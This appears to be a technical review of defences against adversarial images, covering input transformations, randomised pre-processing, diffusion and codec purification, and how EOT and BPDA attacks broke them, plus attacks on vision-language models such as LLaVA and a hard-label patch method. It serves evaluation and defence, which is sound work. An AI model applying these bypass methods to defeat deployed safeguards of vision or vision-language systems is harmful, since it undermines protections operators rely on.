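Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tested five defences on ImageNet. The three simple ones were averaging predictions over 30 random crops, reducing colour depth to 3 bits, and applying JPEG compression at quality 75.

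The fourth, total variance minimisation, discards about half of the pixel values at random and looks for the smoothest picture that fits the rest. If $x$ is the image and the mask $M$ is 1 for values that the software keeps and 0 for the others, the new picture $z$ solves

$$\min_z \lVert M \odot (z - x) \rVert_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation described earlier, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to smoothness. A faint perturbation adds many small differences between neighbours, so the smoothest fit leaves most of it out.

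The fifth, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from 5-by-5-pixel pieces of clean photographs. It searches a library of a million pieces for close matches to each part of the picture, so the attacker can influence only which pieces the software picks.

Guo and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 for each defence. Their attacker had the retrained network's weights but didn't know about the transformation. The L2 norm of the perturbations averaged 6% of the image's L2 norm. The table gives accuracy for three of the defences. For comparison, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified about 76% of clean images correctly.

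| Attack | Random crops | Total variance minimisation | Quilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| Fast method | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% |
| Iterative method | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% |

Guo and colleagues found colour reduction and JPEG to be weak defences in this setting. They expected total variance minimisation and quilting to resist better-informed attackers too, because both methods use randomness and are hard to differentiate through.

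Athalye, Carlini and Wagner overcame both obstacles. They used expectation over transformation (EOT) against random cropping, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) against colour reduction and JPEG, and both methods together against total variance minimisation and quilting. Against the strongest defence, accuracy fell to 0% and the classifier chose the attacker's target class every time. Measured as a vector, the perturbation was 1% of the image's length, or a little over one brightness step per value in a mid-grey picture. They give no separate accuracy for the other four defences, but report that an attacker can bypass each one. They add that quilting may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how the software does it.

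### Randomised defences

The same team broke a 2018 defence by Xie and colleagues that randomly changes each image's size and position. The software resizes the picture to a side length $r$ between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at random in a blank 331-pixel frame. The number of possible outcomes is

$$\sum_{r=299}^{330} (332 - r)^2 = 12{,}528$$

Xie and colleagues' strongest attack was designed for a small, fixed selection of these outcomes, and it left accuracy at 32.8% on images the classifier had originally labelled correctly. They dismissed attacking a wider range as computationally impossible. EOT avoids this problem by sampling only some outcomes at each step, and it reduced accuracy to 0.0% with a perturbation budget of about 8. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

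Even EOT turned out to be largely unnecessary. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) repeated these attacks with a single random sample per step. The original attack on random resizing used 30,000 gradient calculations, while an ordinary iterative attack succeeded on every image with 200. Another iterative attack, using 1,000 calculations, succeeded 99% of the time against a defence from Guo and colleagues. An iterative attack gets a new random outcome at each step, so it averages over the randomness without EOT.

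Later defences added more randomness. BaRT draws on 25 kinds of transformation, each with random settings, and lasted about three years before Sitawarin and colleagues broke it. Gao and colleagues argue that this approach has a built-in limit. Heavy randomness lowers accuracy, so operators retrain the model on randomised images. Retraining makes the model more invariant, so its answers depend less on the random outcome. A perfectly invariant model would behave as if the images had not been transformed, and the protection would disappear.

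They prove this for a simple case. Each input is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 around its class, +1 or −1, and the classifier reports the number's sign. An attacker can move the number by up to $\varepsilon$. Of the answers that were correct before the attack, the share that stay correct is

$$\frac{\Phi(1-\varepsilon)}{\Phi(1)}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Retraining moves the classifier's threshold to cancel the average shift, and a majority vote over many random draws cancels the rest. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, their formulas give these results:

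| Defence | Correct, no attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Random shift, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The random shift makes the classifier more robust by the measure in the last column, which Gao and colleagues use. But the classifier gives fewer correct answers under attack than with no defence, because the shift causes more errors than it prevents.

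Gao and colleagues found the same trade-off in practice with six of BaRT's transformations and a set of photographs in ten classes. Retraining raised clean accuracy above 90%, but attacks then succeeded nearly every time. They accept that randomness hinders attackers who know little about the transformations and can send only a few queries, though such attackers may still work out the processing.

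### Rebuilding the image

Purification defences use a model trained on clean pictures to replace the image with a similar one that looks more natural. PixelDefend, an early example, appeared to keep 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. Its designers thought it impractical to attack the whole process, partly because gradients shrink over its many steps. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used BPDA to approximate the gradients and reduced accuracy to 9%.

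Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021), in *All You Need is RAW*, convert the picture back into an estimate of the camera's raw readings. A neural network and a conventional image signal processor (ISP) each turn those readings into a colour picture, and the defence blends the two. Against an iterative attack with a budget of 4 that was not designed to get around the defence, ResNet-101 was 66.2% accurate, compared with 44.4% with total variance minimisation and 21.7% with JPEG. Training the conversion on simulated raw images instead of real sensor data lowered accuracy to 47.3%.

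Under BPDA, the raw-form defence kept 38.9% accuracy, while six other defences fell to between 0.03% and 6.4%. However, Zhang and colleagues ran the test themselves and modified their defence for it. They had included the conventional ISP because it has no usable gradient. The neural network does the same job and has a usable gradient, so an attacker could use it as BPDA's substitute for the ISP. An independent test of that attack would be stronger evidence.

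Diffusion-based purification adds noise to the image, then uses an image generator to remove the noise in small steps. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Lee and Kim defeated a prominent 2022 version by Nie and colleagues, then tested their own improved version only with the same attack. The improved version kept 42.2% accuracy at a budget of 4.

Räber and colleagues first attacked the improved defence using a neural network trained to imitate the purifier. At a budget of 8, the classifier scored 69% on 100 attacked images and 68% on clean ones, so the attack had no effect. They then computed gradients through a lighter version of the purifier itself. This attack reduced accuracy to about 20%, after allowing for images that the system misclassified anyway. The test covered only 64 images and took two days on two powerful graphics processors.

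### Do realistic codecs resist attack?

*Keep It Real* is mainly about learned codecs, which are much faster. Räber and colleagues had found earlier that these codecs removed many perturbations. In this paper they looked at realism, meaning how closely the decoded pictures as a group resemble natural photographs. A realistic codec may replace the exact texture of a tree's leaves with an invented but plausible one.

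One codec, CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting, which allowed a comparison of two versions of the same network. The attack used the codec's true gradients and targeted the codec and ResNet-50 together, with a perturbation budget of 4.

| Attack steps | Accuracy, low realism | Accuracy, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
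| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

Many of the paper's other comparisons used 10 attack steps, which makes the realistic codec look almost twice as robust as it does after 400. Some of the codec's advantage also comes from better clean accuracy. Even so, after 400 steps the classifier kept 31% of its clean accuracy with the high-realism codec and 17% with the low-realism one.

Räber and colleagues' results for other defences show that a weak attack can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Hyperprior, a codec not trained for realism, kept 78.9% accuracy after a 400-step attack using its true gradients, about the same as when they replaced those gradients with random numbers. Accuracy fell to 1.0% when they used gradients from a network trained to imitate the codec. Compressing images 50 times with JPEG appeared to preserve 67.9% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8, but an attack that included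 only one round of compression cut accuracy to 7.1%. They had previously thought that repeated compression improved robustness, and now attribute most of the apparent benefit to unusable gradients.

CRDR doesn't fail in this way. Accuracy levels off between 200 and 400 steps and falls to 1.3% when the budget rises to 16, which suggests that its gradients are useful. At that budget, the imitation network sometimes produced a stronger attack than the true gradients, which Räber and colleagues take as a sign that the true gradients were becoming less useful. However, the imitation attack had 100 steps and the true-gradient attack had only 10. When both had 100 steps, the true gradients reduced accuracy to 2.5%, compared with 8.0% for the imitation.

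At both realism settings, the loss still changes much more erratically with the codec than without it, so a better optimiser might find more adversarial images. Realism probably makes attacks harder, but 19.2% is best read as an upper limit on accuracy against a well-prepared attacker.

### Tests on vision-language models

Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, tested an attack on LLaVA against random resizing, JPEG compression and diffusion-based restoration, and report that it withstood all three better than rival attacks did. This is weak evidence that image perturbations survive processing, because the attack also alters the text prompt, which image processing can't repair. In a separate test without these defences, the model's answers scored 0.87 for similarity to the attacker's chosen phrase under the full attack, 0.68 with only the text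 altered and 0.42 with no attack. Even a perfect image filter could therefore leave much of the effect in place.

JPEG compression also did little against the 2026 attack on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 described earlier. In *SteeringFrames* (November 2026), mild blur removed an ordinary perturbation without reducing question-answering accuracy, but removing a perturbation trained to survive processing lowered accuracy from 70% to between 60% and 64%.

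### The cost in clean accuracy

An added processing step usually affects every image, including those that were never attacked. The defences of Guo and colleagues reduced ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points, even after retraining. The realistic codec lowered the accuracy of a newer version of the network from about 81% to 62%.

Whether the codec is worth using depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose the unprotected classifier gets every attacked image wrong and all errors matter equally. The codec lowers accuracy by about 19 points on clean images and raises it by about 19 on attacked ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than roughly half of all images are attacked. If attackers ignore the codec, accuracy on attacked images is about 60%, and the break-even point falls to about a quarter. An operator could avoid some of the loss on clean images by processing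 only suspicious ones, but would then need a reliable way to identify them.

Adversarial training gave better results in the same study. Eleven classifiers trained for robustness had accuracies of 76% to 81% on clean images and 58% to 71% under attack at a budget of 4. Many were larger than ResNet-50, so the training doesn't explain all of the difference. Adding the realistic codec, this time at a high quality setting, lowered the accuracy of all eleven by 1 to 3 points on clean images and 4 to 6 points on attacked ones.

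These experiments used everyday photographs. The processing could degrade small objects in overhead images more, because a car 15 pixels long spans only three of the patches used in quilting. Codecs and purifiers that generate plausible detail could also add or remove something an analyst needs to see.

Computing time is another constraint. Räber and colleagues report that the improved diffusion defence took over an hour to process 100 images, compared with 1.5 seconds for the CRDR codec. At those speeds, purifying a satellite scene of 1,764 tiles would take more than 17 hours with the diffusion defence and about 26 seconds with CRDR.

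### What a fair test needs

A fair test of a defence should include clean images that have gone through the same processing, and it should measure accuracy across all images. Otherwise, a defence can look useful because its processing has already caused errors on the images an attacker would have targeted. Images with random noise of the same size as the perturbation help separate the effect of the attack from ordinary disturbance.

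Testers can use approximations to compute gradients, but should take the final measurement with the operator's own camera, codec, resizing code and tile grid, in their normal order. They should also let the attacker prepare for the whole processing chain, since adding a defence to existing compression and resizing may change which perturbations survive.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that a defence should be tested against an attacker who at least knows the model's design and training method and can query the system. If the defence claims to withstand full access, the attacker should also have the weights and know every processing step, including the range of any random settings but not the values drawn for a particular image. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, because a defence is not more robust just because it takes ten times as long to attack.

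Attackers who can query the complete system can succeed without knowing which processing steps it uses. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replaces the most sensitive blocks of an image with noise, then improves the noise using only the model's written answers.

Testers also have to check that the attack itself works. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list several warning signs:

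- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attacker without the weights does better than one with them.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate, or an unlimited budget doesn't bring it to 100%.
- Random search finds adversarial images that the gradient-based attack misses.

Hyperprior clearly showed the second sign. At a budget of 4, an attack that ignored the codec reduced accuracy to 48.8%, while one that used the codec's true gradients left accuracy at 78.8%.

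Finally, testers should try several attacks and count an image as safe only if all of them fail on it. If one attack fools the model on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, each alone leaves the model with 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can choose between them succeeds every time.
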